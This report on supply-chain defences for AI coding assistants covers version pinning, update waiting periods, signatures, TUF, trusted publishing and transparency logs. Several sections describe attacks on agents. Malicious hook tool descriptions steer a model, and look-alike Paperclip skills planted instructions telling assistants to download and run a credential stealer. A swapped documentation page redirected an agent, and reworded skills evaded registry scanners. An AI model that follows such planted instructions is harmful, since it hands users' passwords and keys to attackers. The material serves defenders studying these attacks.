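A second experiment tried to measure how much protection the model gives when it can choose whether to act. The researchers used hooks to show the model 50 malicious tool descriptions. The attack succeeded in 28 cases, compared with 46 when they used hooks to pursue the same aims directly. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's role, but in 12 of the 22 failures the hook never started, so the model had nothing to refuse. When the hook did start, the attack succeeded about three times in four.

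### What scanners missed, and what would help

Li and colleagues also tested whether security scanners could recognise the malicious plugins. They gave three scanners 40 malicious samples and 40 harmless ones:

| Scanner | Malicious samples found, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program | 0 |
| Semgrep, a code scanner, with five general rules | 19 |
| HookPolicy, eight rules the researchers wrote for hooks | 20 |
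| All three together | 21 |

Together the scanners missed 19 samples, or 47.5%. Semgrep and HookPolicy caught almost the same samples, so running both added little. None of the scanners raised a false alarm, but the harmless samples were artificial and low-risk, and real plugins would probably be harder to clear. The test did not include specialised commercial products, which might do better. Still, detection is difficult because the same command, such as one that reads a settings file, may steal data in one plugin and be essential to the legitimate function of another.

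The researchers' main remedy is to stop a new hook from inheriting the user's approval of the plugin. When they assumed this rule, the attack's success rate on Claude Code fell from 92% to zero. The zero follows from the rule itself, since a hook that the harness refuses to load can't do anything. It doesn't measure how many users would approve the new hook if asked. The researchers also recommend signing a plugin's commands as well as its description, and giving each hook only the permissions it needs. They reported the problem to the makers of the affected harnesses and were awaiting replies when they published.

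### Skills that turned malicious in July 2026

Attackers have already used this method against real users. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, someone set up a look-alike of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, on 2 July 2026 and copied its entire public project. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel, and were still identical to the real ones.

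On 11 July the attacker added a setup document to the copies, with instructions for assistants to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker. An assistant would open this document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, so someone who read only those would have found nothing wrong. The listings kept their names and existing install counts, and on the same day they reached eighth place on the registry's list of trending skills.

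Zenity Labs noticed the skills late on 1 August while looking for examples for a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family. That total may count the same person more than once, because one user could install several of the skills or the same one repeatedly. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were.

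The skills described in The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* were clean for only six days and kept trending for three weeks after the change, so most of the installs probably came when the skills were already harmful. The article attributes the attack's success to the attackers' patience in waiting for downloads to accumulate, but the clean period may have mattered more because it let the skills get listed and ranked while they contained nothing harmful. People who installed a clean copy in those six days would presumably have received the bad instructions only if they fetched a newer version.

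The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI that month. Other people spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the altered skills stayed up for 22 days. Skill registries are much younger than PyPI, which has had years to attract researchers and automated scanners that examine new uploads.

Registries' checks at publication are also unreliable. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) built a copy of the checks used by another registry, ClawHub, and reworded malicious skills to get past them. Depending on the method, 36.5% to 100% of the skills avoided a verdict that would have blocked them.

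Zenity (2026), the company behind Zenity Labs, reports that a malicious skill other than the Paperclip copies was installed more than 250,000 times over several months before anyone detected it. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a reason to make the problem look large. It announced these findings together with a free service that runs a skill in a sealed environment, with fake credentials as bait, and records what happens. This can reveal behaviour that a reader of the skill would miss, but a test on 10 July would have found nothing wrong with the setup instructions that turned malicious a day later.

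### A skill whose file never changed

A publisher can also change what a skill does without editing it. In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated this with a skill advertised as a way to design a web page for the user's brand. Its instructions were to follow the documentation for a Google design tool, but the link led to a look-alike site that AIR owned. After the skill passed review, AIR replaced the site's contents.

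In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the traces the experiment left on GitHub and found no malicious code in the file. It is normal to tell an assistant to consult the latest documentation for new software. To catch the trick, a reviewer would have needed to know the real address of Google's tool. The file was still publicly available in September.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's claim that the skill reached 26,000 agents and got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. The 26,000 figure comes from AIR, which sells security products, but the method doesn't depend on that number. The skill file itself didn't change, so its content hash would have matched throughout, and a harness that asked for approval again whenever the file changed would never have asked. A defence would also have to cover the outside page, either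 by keeping an approved copy or by stopping the assistant from treating newly downloaded text as instructions.

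## Pinning versions and delaying updates

Besides pinning what an installer may accept, users can set a *waiting period*, so that the installer refuses a new version until it has been public for a set time. Both defences are easy to automate because neither requires anyone to judge whether an update is malicious, but they hold back security fixes as well as attacks.

### What a pin checks

The weakest pin names only an allowed source, such as npm or a company's own plugin marketplace, and the installer checks the address before downloading anything. Version 12 of npm applies such a rule by default and no longer fetches dependencies from Git projects or arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows it, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This stops a package from bringing in code from an attacker's website, but it doesn't stop a harmful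 release from the approved source. All five compromised official updates came from the marketplace or registry that users had meant to use.

A *version pin* also specifies the release. In an npm project, `1.2.0` accepts only that release, while `^1.2.0` accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to but not including 2.0.0. npm writes the looser form by default so that projects get bug fixes automatically, but this also lets in a malicious 1.2.1 if an attacker publishes one.

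The installer compares version numbers when it chooses what to download, so a version pin would have kept existing Cline users off version 2.3.0. But a version pin doesn't verify the code itself, so an attacker who could write to the cache of Cursor's marketplace could have put malicious code under a number that users had already pinned.

A label such as `latest` does not pin a version, because it can be moved to a different release. Even an exact version number fixes only the version first installed if the program updates itself, as Claude Code normally does.

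Checking each download against a recorded content hash would let the installer detect a swapped file, whatever its version number. But if the recorded hash comes from the user's first download, a harmful first copy becomes the approved one, and the installer will then reject a clean replacement. Using a hash that the publisher lists separately would catch a harmful first copy from a dishonest download service.

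A hash also misses changes outside the file, as AIR's web-design skill showed. Dependencies can cause the same problem. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep researchers in which a script named an outside package without fixing its version. When the script was reviewed, the package was harmless or did not exist yet. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the script would download it on its next run, although nothing in the skill had changed. The paper notes that pins and lockfiles would prevent this with almost no effort from the skill's author. But here the author is the attacker, so a registry or harness would have to require pins.

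Users have no file to hash for a remote MCP server or for the model itself. A harness can hash the tool definitions that a server sends, but it then has to ask the user for approval again whenever a definition changes.

A lockfile also covers *indirect dependencies*, the packages that a project's own dependencies need, but only while the developer installs from it. When the developer regenerates the lockfile, the installer picks new versions wherever the project's rules allow. If that happens during an attack, the lockfile records the malicious version and its hash.

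Developers had to check their projects in September 2026 after an attacker published malicious versions of MemOS, an open-source memory system for AI agents. *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026) relays the advice to pin the last clean versions, 0.1.20 on npm and 2.0.33 on PyPI, and to search lockfiles for the affected packages.

### Why pinning only direct dependencies can fail

Security guides often tell developers to pin their direct dependencies, the packages that their project itself names. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) tested this advice on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects. They used npm's ability to reconstruct what it would have installed on a past date. For five dates over a year, they compared each project under its real version rules with a copy in which every direct dependency was pinned. They counted all *floating* dependencies,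 direct or indirect, meaning those that would accept a new version automatically.

Pinning lowered the median number of floating dependencies only from 65 to 60. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones, and its developers could not change the version rules in other people's packages. Using a model, the researchers estimated that pinning *increased* the number of floating dependencies in projects with more than about 498 dependencies, which made up about 26% of the GitHub projects.

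The increase comes from how npm handles conflicting version requirements. Suppose a project uses a package called `date-tools` and also `calendar-view`, which needs `date-tools` 1.4 or later. If the project accepts any 1.x version, npm can install a single copy that works for both. If the developer pins `date-tools` to 1.2.0, npm has to install that version for the project and a newer one for `calendar-view`. Each copy may need further packages, many of which aren't pinned. Most other installers allow only one version of each package, so pinning there would help little but wouldn't cause this increase.

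The experiment probably makes pinning look somewhat worse than it is. The researchers fixed each dependency at the oldest version the project accepted, but a developer who starts pinning today would more likely choose the current version and have fewer conflicts. They also assumed that nobody updated a pin by hand all year. Under that assumption, the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.13 to 2.70, and the average number of outdated direct dependencies rose from 5.96 to 8.78.

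The title is also broader than the finding. He et al. recommend that application developers use a lockfile, which pins every dependency, and 44% of the GitHub projects in their sample did. But a lockfile works only for the top-level project, so the lockfile used by an assistant's developers does not normally control what npm fetches when a user installs the assistant, unless the developers bundle the dependencies into the release.

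Their alternative is for a few maintainers to check updates on everyone's behalf. In a second simulation, an attacker took over one of the 1,000 npm packages whose compromise would spread furthest. With no defence, the average attack reached 1.93% of all npm downloads. The researchers then supposed that the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update, which cut the average reach by 30%. If npm also let those packages pass their pins for indirect dependencies on to users, the reduction would be 76%, or 51% with only 20 packages.

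These are best-case figures because the simulated maintainers reviewed every update immediately and recognised every malicious one. The larger figures also depend on a feature that npm doesn't offer. Still, recruiting and paying 100 careful reviewers is far more realistic than persuading every developer to read every update.

He et al. also assumed in their simulation that a malicious release stays available for a long time, citing an earlier average of 209 days. They accept that malicious updates would do much less damage if registries removed them quickly. Registries now often do this for popular packages, and waiting periods depend on such quick removal.

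### How long to wait

Waiting periods began as protection against unreliable releases. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that the update tool Renovate introduced one in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Later waiting periods were a response to attacks. When pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, added one, its lead maintainer argued that registries usually remove malicious versions within an hour (Kochan, *pnpm 10.16*).

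*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strictly enforced one-day wait would have blocked 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have blocked 40. Every release with a known removal time was removed within 2.5 days, so in this sample a three-day wait would have worked as well as a seven-day one.

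The sample consists of attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, mostly on popular packages, so it probably overstates how well waiting works for obscure ones. It also provides little evidence about newer kinds of registry. The fake Paperclip skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days after they turned malicious, longer than any of these waits.

Installers have different defaults:

| Tool | Default wait | What happens in practice |
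|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | None | The user can set a number of days; the installation fails if no version is old enough |
| pnpm 11 and later | One day | Installs a newer version anyway if no suitable one is old enough |
| Yarn 4, recent versions | One day | The user can set the wait to zero |
| Dependabot | Three days | Does not delay security updates |

Kochan's *pnpm 11.0* describes the pnpm default. JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, a notice warning customers that new packages may seem to be missing for a day, describes the Yarn default. A three-day wait became the default in July 2026 for Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates to a project's developers, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

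By default, pnpm waits one day before installing a new release, but it skips the wait if no older release satisfies the version a project asks for. Santos-Grueiro reports that since version 11.1.3, pnpm enforces the wait strictly if the user sets it explicitly. Setting a one-day wait therefore gives more protection than relying on the one-day default. Newer versions also recheck the lockfile at installation, which helps if a developer created it during an attack.

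An update delay also has to handle labels such as `latest`, which can be moved from one version to another. According to Socket, if `latest` points to a version that is too new, pnpm uses the newest version that is old enough and has the same major number (for example, 2.x).

Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot and found that only 135 had set a waiting period by the end of April 2026, before Dependabot's default changed. Seven days was by far the most common choice. Of the 75 projects that gave security as their only reason, 43 had acted on a warning from an automated checking tool. Many developers therefore seem to have been following a tool's advice rather than weighing the risks themselves.

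Settings can also fail silently. One project in the study had misnamed the setting, so Dependabot delayed nothing. The theft that led to the Nx Console attack began in a project with a seven-day rule that its old installer ignored. A developer would have noticed nothing in either case, because an installation looks the same with or without the delay. Developers can only be sure the delay works by requesting a version that is too new and checking that the tool blocks it.

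These settings don't apply to editor extensions or to assistants that update themselves. The closest substitute is to turn off automatic updates and install new versions by hand. VS Code lets users do this for all extensions or for a single one, including assistants installed as extensions. Claude Code already requires manual updates when installed through Homebrew or a Linux package manager, as do its third-party plugins by default. But these delays have no end date, so a user who forgets to update will miss every security fix.

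### A one-day wait applied to recorded attacks

A waiting period avoids a malicious release completely if somebody removes it before the wait ends. Otherwise, the user can still receive it for the rest of the *exposure window*, the time when the harmful version is available to download. The table shows how a one-day wait would have affected six attacks if every update channel had offered one.

| Update | Exposure window | Time left after a one-day wait |
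|---|---|---|
| Nx Console 18.95.0 | 18 minutes on one marketplace, 36 on another | None |
| MemOS | About 3.5 hours | None |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours | None |
| Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace | About 11 hours | None |
| Trivy extension 1.8.12 | About 34 hours | About 10 hours |
| Amazon Q Developer 1.84.0 | About 6 days | About 5 days |

The MemOS figure is the least certain. 林 says the malicious versions appeared between 2:23 and 5:55 a.m. UTC on 23 September, but this may be the period in which the attacker published them, not the whole time they were available. AWS gives no duration for Amazon Q. Press reports date the release to 17 July 2025, and AWS published its bulletin on 23 July.

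A one-day wait would have worked for Cursor if the marketplace had counted from the moment each file arrived in its cache. If it had counted from the date attached to the version number, an attacker could have avoided the wait by putting harmful code under an older version number. A waiting period is therefore safest when combined with a content hash.

A three-day wait would also have avoided the Trivy extension, and a seven-day wait would have avoided all six. The two updates meant to hijack assistants lasted longest. With only two cases, this could easily be chance, but people and scanners may take longer to recognise a malicious written instruction than a password-stealing program.

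Attackers can also avoid some of the newer defaults. npm 12 no longer runs dependencies' installation scripts unless the user allows them, which would probably have blocked the extra step in Cline 2.3.0. The malicious MemOS code ran without such a script, both when the OpenClaw agent started and whenever the agent looked something up in memory. Each lookup also passed the user's current prompt to the malware. A one-day wait would have protected users however the code started, if somebody removed it before the wait ended.

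### The cost of delayed fixes

A user who delays updates also keeps known security flaws for longer. On 23 June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) announced fixes for two flaws in the Amazon Q plugins for four code editors. With one of the flaws, the plugin could automatically run commands from a malicious project's configuration files if a developer opened the project and agreed to trust it. AWS offered no workaround, so only an update would fix it. A user who delayed updates by seven days would have kept the flaw until 30 June, while its description was public.

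How much that week mattered would depend on the user's work. A developer who opened only their own small team's projects faced little danger from this flaw. Someone who reviewed strangers' code every day was much more exposed, because an attacker only had to send them a project and persuade them to trust it.

The trade-off is between a risk that falls as the wait gets longer and one that rises. For a wait of *d* days, the total risk from one update is roughly

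M × S(d) + V × d

M is the chance that the update is malicious, and S(d) is the share of malicious releases still available after *d* days. V is the daily chance that somebody exploits a flaw the update would have fixed. For simplicity, both kinds of attack count as equally harmful.

Santos-Grueiro's sample gives values for S: 5 out of 41 after one day, and at most 1 out of 41 after three or seven days. There are no reliable values for M and V, which would differ between programs anyway. The next table shows the expected number of successful attacks per 100,000 updates for three values of V, assuming for illustration that 10 of those updates are malicious.

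| Wait | V = 0.1 per 100,000 | V = 1 per 100,000 | V = 10 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 day | 1.3 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| 3 days | 0.5 | 3.2 | 30.2 |
| 7 days | 0.9 | 7.2 | 70.2 |

A three-day wait is best when attackers rarely exploit the old version, and a one-day wait is best when the risk is moderate. When attackers are actively exploiting a flaw, even a one-day wait does more harm than good. In all three columns, seven days is worse than three, because in this sample the extra four days catch nothing more while the old flaws remain. Seven-day waits may therefore be popular more because of habit than evidence, although a longer wait would have helped with Amazon Q.

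The table also strongly supports treating security fixes separately. Dependabot proposes them immediately. When a user asks pnpm to repair known vulnerabilities, it exempts the minimum fixed version listed in each security advisory from the wait. npm's exemption is broader. According to npm's documentation, a user can exempt a package by name, which lets in its newest version. If an attacker later takes over the package, the exemption lets the malicious release in too. Without an exemption, npm's repair command keeps the vulnerable version and warns that the wait has blocked the fix.

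Tanaka and colleagues found five projects that permanently exempted particular packages from the wait, including security-critical ones such as cryptography libraries, where a fast fix matters most. These packages may also be attractive targets for attackers, so exempting them permanently is risky. Exempting only one reviewed version would avoid most of that risk.

Users who turn off an assistant's automatic updates have to follow the maker's security bulletins and decide for themselves which updates are urgent.

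### When nobody finds the problem in time

A waiting period works only if someone else finds the malicious release and gets it removed before the wait ends. If everybody waited, there might be no early users to notice the attack, and the wait would only postpone it.

The objection is partly right. Security companies and researchers scan new releases without waiting for users to install them, and publishers may notice a release they didn't make. A maintainer discovered the Nx Console attack by reading a routine email, so it would have come to light even if every user had been waiting. But some warnings come from users who see something odd, and those would arrive later. An MCP server with a few dozen users may have no scanner or researcher checking it, so waiting a week might bring no more scrutiny than waiting an hour.

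Waiting also works poorly against code that does nothing at first. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that a wait does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or a compromised build system. An attacker who knows that most users wait three days can write code that stays inactive for ten. A researcher who runs the release during those three days would see normal behaviour. Someone who reads the code might still find the harmful part, so the attacker also has to hide it well.

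If waiting becomes common, more attackers will presumably accept that extra work. The short exposure windows of recent years come from attacks on users who mostly installed updates immediately, so attackers gained little by being patient. The three-day wait could become less effective as more people adopt it.

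## Signatures and proof of where an update was built

A waiting period gives other people time to notice a bad release. A *digital signature* lets the installer check whether a release came from the expected publisher, even if nobody has examined it yet.

To sign releases, a publisher creates two matching keys, which are very long numbers. The publisher keeps the *private key* secret and gives the *public key* to every user. For each release, the publisher's software computes a signature from the private key and the file's content hash. The user's installer checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the file. The same public key works for every later release, whereas a pinned hash can only match a file that already exists.

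A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is safe or that the signer rightfully held the key. A dishonest publisher can sign a rug pull, and a thief who copies the key can sign anything. Publishers can also sign harmful files by mistake. In the Amazon Q attack, the outsider's code was already in the project when Amazon's system built the release, so Amazon's signature on it would have been genuine.

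The installer also needs a trustworthy copy of the public key. An attacker who controls a download server can replace the update, the signature and the public key together, so publishers usually build the public key into the program. A publisher's name on a marketplace page is no substitute for a signature check, since the tampered Claude Code extension carried Anthropic's name. If the editor had required a signature from Anthropic and already had the matching public key, the swap would probably have failed.

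### The Update Framework

Simple signing has two weaknesses. Whoever steals the one private key controls every future update, and old releases stay validly signed, so an attacker can offer users last year's version with its known security holes. The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for update systems that addresses both. Work on it began in late 2009, according to its specification, and built on earlier research that had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers.

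TUF divides the signing among four roles. Each role has its own keys and its own signed file:

| Role | What its file lists | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys for every role, and how many must sign | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each update file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Preferably offline |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file | Online, so that a program can sign automatically |

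Suppose an assistant's harness uses TUF and looks for an update. It already has a trusted root file, because the maker shipped one with the program. It then works through the files in order:

1. It asks for a newer root file, in case the maker has replaced any keys.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date and the version number.
3. It downloads the snapshot file and compares its hash with the one in the timestamp file.
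4. It downloads the targets file and compares its version number with the one in the snapshot file.
5. It downloads the update and compares its hash and size with those in the targets file.

The harness installs the update only if every check passes.

The version numbers prevent a *rollback attack*, in which the attacker offers an old release again. If the harness has received version 12 of the targets file, it rejects version 9, even though its signature is genuine.

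An attacker could instead mount a *freeze attack*, sending the files that were current last week so that the harness can't detect that a new security fix exists. Expiry dates expose this attack, which version checks miss because the version numbers never go down. If the timestamp file is valid for one day, the harness can detect the problem by tomorrow. An attacker who controls the connection can still block the fix, but the harness can warn the user. Expiry dates matter most on a new machine, where the harness has no earlier version numbers to compare.

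The timestamp key has to be online because a program uses it to sign a new file every day or so, and being online makes it the easiest key to steal. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives this risk as a reason for keeping the timestamp and snapshot files separate, so that the snapshot keys can stay offline. A thief with only the timestamp key can delay updates but can't approve a malicious one.

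The targets role can also *delegate*, or let other people's keys approve particular files. A plugin marketplace could let each author sign only their own plugins, so a thief who stole one author's key could not sign anyone else's. This would not protect users from a dishonest marketplace operator, who could delegate the same plugin to somebody else.

### When a thief steals one of three keys

Every role can have several keys and a *threshold*, which is the number of keys that must sign. Suppose three employees, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each hold one root key, and the threshold is two. A thief copies Chloe's key and uses it to sign a new root file that would give the thief control. Users' programs reject the file because it has only one of the two valid signatures required.

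Ana and Ben then sign a root file that replaces Chloe's key with a new one. Under the rule in the Morphir project documentation from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, the new file must meet the thresholds of both the old list of keys and the new one. Ana's and Ben's keys are on both lists, so their two signatures are enough. Users' programs accept the file and stop trusting the stolen key. Even a laptop that has been switched off for a month, and so still trusts Chloe's old key, is safe from a thief who has only that key.

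If the thief also gets Ben's key before anyone replaces Chloe's, the protection is gone. The Update Framework's specification advises the owners to assume in that case that the attacker has installed malware on users' machines, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from Sigstore, a project that provides free signing tools, describes the defence as a race in which the owners have to add new keys faster than an attacker can steal them.

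We can estimate how much a threshold can help by assuming that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, that the thefts are independent, and that nobody replaces a stolen key during the year.

| Rule | Chance that a thief can sign this year |
|---|---|
| One key | 1% |
| Three keys, any one is enough | About 3% |
| Three keys, two must sign | About 0.03% |

With three keys and a threshold of one, the publisher is worse off than with a single key. Nx Console's release rule worked this way, since any core contributor could publish alone. The 0.03% figure is optimistic because thefts are often not independent. If Ana and Ben keep their keys in the same password manager, an attacker who breaks into it gets both keys.

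### Trusted publishing and provenance attestations

Looking after offline keys is a lot to ask of a volunteer who maintains one small package, so registries have mostly tried something easier: removing the need for a long-lived secret. With *trusted publishing*, a maintainer tells the registry which GitHub project and *workflow* may publish the package. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs on its own computers, in this case to build and upload a release. When it runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the project and the workflow. The registry checks the token against the maintainer's settings and issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes, so a thief who later finds it in an old log file can't use it.

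PyPI introduced the method in April 2023, and over 13,000 projects had adopted it by May 2025, according to a guide published that month by Larson of the Python Software Foundation. npm followed in July 2025.

The same token makes it easy to produce a *provenance attestation*, a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package. According to npm's documentation, npm adds one automatically when a workflow on GitHub or GitLab publishes a public package from a public project. It adds none if the source code is private, so users of a closed-source assistant can't get this evidence. Publishers can also turn attestations off. A missing attestation is therefore normal for many packages and is suspicious mainly when earlier versions had one.

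*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that all of Cline's legitimate npm releases before version 2.3.0 came from its GitHub workflow, with attestations. Version 2.3.0 was published from an ordinary user account and had none. StepSecurity, a security company that monitors npm for such changes, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared.

Users nevertheless downloaded the bad version about 4,000 times before Cline replaced it. StepSecurity could raise an alarm, but the installers on users' machines did not act on the same evidence. An installer that refused any version without an attestation when the previous version had one would have blocked 2.3.0 as soon as it was published. It would occasionally block a legitimate release too, for instance when a maintainer publishes by hand because GitHub is down. That seems a minor inconvenience, since the user can stay on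 the previous version for a day.

Cline could also have prevented the attack by turning on the npm setting that disallows tokens for a package. Adopting trusted publishing does not cancel a package's old tokens, and the attacker used one that still worked. npm recommends disallowing tokens once trusted publishing works.

### Malware with valid attestations

Attackers can also take over the build process, which gives their malware a genuine attestation. The TanStack attack of May 2026, which later led to the theft at Nx, worked this way. Kurmi (2026) reports that the attacker used hijacked tokens to publish through TanStack's own release workflow, and that the malicious packages carried valid attestations at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used standard for build security.

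AppSec Santa (2026) quotes TanStack's explanation that once a project has set up trusted publishing, "any code path in the workflow can mint a publish-capable token". GitHub's token identifies the workflow, so malware running inside the workflow has the same identity as the legitimate build script. An attestation can therefore show that a package came from the right build process, but not that the process was free of malware.

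Security Boulevard (2026) reports that the attack also affected two employee devices at OpenAI, which found no evidence that anyone had altered its software.

In June 2026, more than 30 npm packages from Red Hat's cloud services delivered a password-stealing worm, again with valid attestations. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) reports that npm checked the workflow's filename but not the *branch*, the parallel copy of the project from which the workflow ran. The attacker used a throwaway branch and so didn't have to touch the main branch, which had extra protection. The attestations accurately recorded the throwaway branch, but nobody checked which branch they listed. An installer could have caught this by requiring releases to come from the main branch.

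That rule would not have stopped the attack on Tensorlake, whose npm package helps developers run AI applications. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) relays StepSecurity's account, in which somebody added malicious files to the project's main branch on 7 October under a maintainer's name. A day later, the project's own release workflow published them as version 0.5.144. That version probably carried a valid attestation, because it went through the normal release process.

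The malware was also a worm. Socket found that when it spread to a victim's other packages, it created attestations for the infected versions. The files it stole included settings for Claude, Cursor and other AI tools. It also wrote Claude Code settings into any project it could reach, so that it would run again when somebody opened the project in Claude Code.

*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another compromised package with valid provenance, from September. An installer that checks only for a valid attestation would have accepted all of these packages. The check is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to break into a build process when a stolen password would otherwise be enough. But Cline's case probably makes the check look more effective than it will be in future, since attackers now have a worm that can get past it.

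npm's answer is *staged publishing*. The workflow may upload a release but not make it public, and a maintainer has to approve it with a second form of identification, such as a code from a phone. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can approve a release only after a malware scan has finished. An attacker who controlled only the workflow would then need a maintainer's help or a careless click. Maintainers can still choose to let the workflow publish directly, which is faster and leaves the old weakness in place.

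The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, has advised against trusted publishing for high-value packages for now, partly because of gaps in how npm enforced two-factor authentication. That guidance seems to predate staged publishing, which at least partly closes those gaps.

### A flaw in npm's trusted publishing

Trusted publishing also depends on the registry identifying the right project. GitHub gives each project a name and a permanent number, but npm checked only the name until the project had published its first release through trusted publishing. If a maintainer set up trusted publishing and then renamed or deleted the GitHub project before that first release, a stranger could register the abandoned name and publish new versions of the maintainer's package.

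Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that researchers at Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed to this attack and carried it out in full on a package of their own. The exposed packages had just over a million downloads a month in total, or several hundred each on average, so most were probably obscure. Malicious releases would have carried valid attestations. Each attestation would have named the attacker's project, but under an address the real maintainer had once used, so a user who glanced at it might have noticed nothing.

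Two months before npm launched the feature, Larson's guide had warned that attackers could abuse renamed or deleted projects, and had recommended that registries look up the permanent number when a maintainer enters the name. npm waited until the first release to look it up.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing setup now expires unless the project publishes with it within 48 hours (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026). This shortens the period of risk from months or years to two days. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw in the meantime.

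### How a transparency log works

Signatures and attestations let a user check the copy on one machine, but they don't show whether other users received the same copy. An insider at an assistant's maker could sign a special version and send it to one victim. A *transparency log*, a public record that people can add to but not secretly alter, makes this much harder to hide. The harness rejects any update that isn't in the log, so the insider has to list the special version publicly. npm's attestations go into a public log run by Sigstore.

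Users can check the log with hashes instead of trusting its operator to keep the record honest. Suppose the log has four entries, with hashes A, B, C and D. The operator hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. The operator then hashes AB and CD together to get ABCD, the *top hash* for the whole log, and signs and publishes it.

To show that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends the user two hashes, D and AB. The user's program computes C from the entry, combines it with D to get CD, then combines CD with AB. If the result equals the published top hash, the entry is in the log. The proof stays short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. For a log with a million entries, the operator sends about 20 hashes.

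A similar calculation exposes a rewritten log. Suppose the operator later adds four entries, whose combined hash is EFGH. The new top hash is computed from ABCD and EFGH. Anyone who saved ABCD can ask for EFGH, combine the two and compare the result with the new top hash. If the operator had replaced the third entry, the first half of the log would no longer hash to ABCD. To pass the check, the operator would have to find a false value for EFGH that still produced the new top hash when combined with the saved ABCD, which is practically impossible with a sound hash function.

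A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one of them only to the victim. Each log would pass both tests, so people have to compare the top hashes they received to catch this. Some logs therefore have independent *witnesses* who check and sign each new top hash.

A log would have done little to stop the Tensorlake release, because it would have accurately recorded a malicious package. The record might help investigators afterwards, since an attestation identifies the exact version of the source code, which would help them find the change that introduced the malware. A log entry for Anthropic's genuine extension could have exposed Cursor's tampered copy, because the hashes would not have matched, but only if the editor had checked the log before installing it.

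### If someone can forge signatures

All these methods assume that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on software updates. They said that the newer *post-quantum* standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

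If the weaknesses did affect update signatures, a threshold might not help much. An attacker who can forge one signature can usually forge a second as easily if both keys use the same method. TUF allows each key to use a different method. Its reference software supports three, RSA, Ed25519 and ECDSA, but the last two rely on closely related mathematics and none is post-quantum.

The Update Framework's specification lets publishers add other signing methods, so they could switch to post-quantum keys the way Ana and Ben replaced Chloe's. They would have to switch before anyone could forge the old signatures, because users' programs accept new keys only if enough of the old ones have signed for them.

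## Rules for deciding which changes need fresh approval

A valid signature on an update does not determine whether the user's earlier approval should cover the new version. A harness could ask again after every change, but Kraishan's census of the MCP registry found that changes are common, and people who get too many requests may stop reading them. The harness therefore needs a rule for which changes to ask about.

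The simplest rule is never to ask again once the user has approved a tool's name. At the other extreme, the harness can pin the whole tool definition and ask whenever any part of it changes. Two other rules fall between these. With a *compatibility* check, the harness asks only if the update would break old calls to the tool. It can also ask only if the update would give the tool more power.

### A new argument in Desktop Commander

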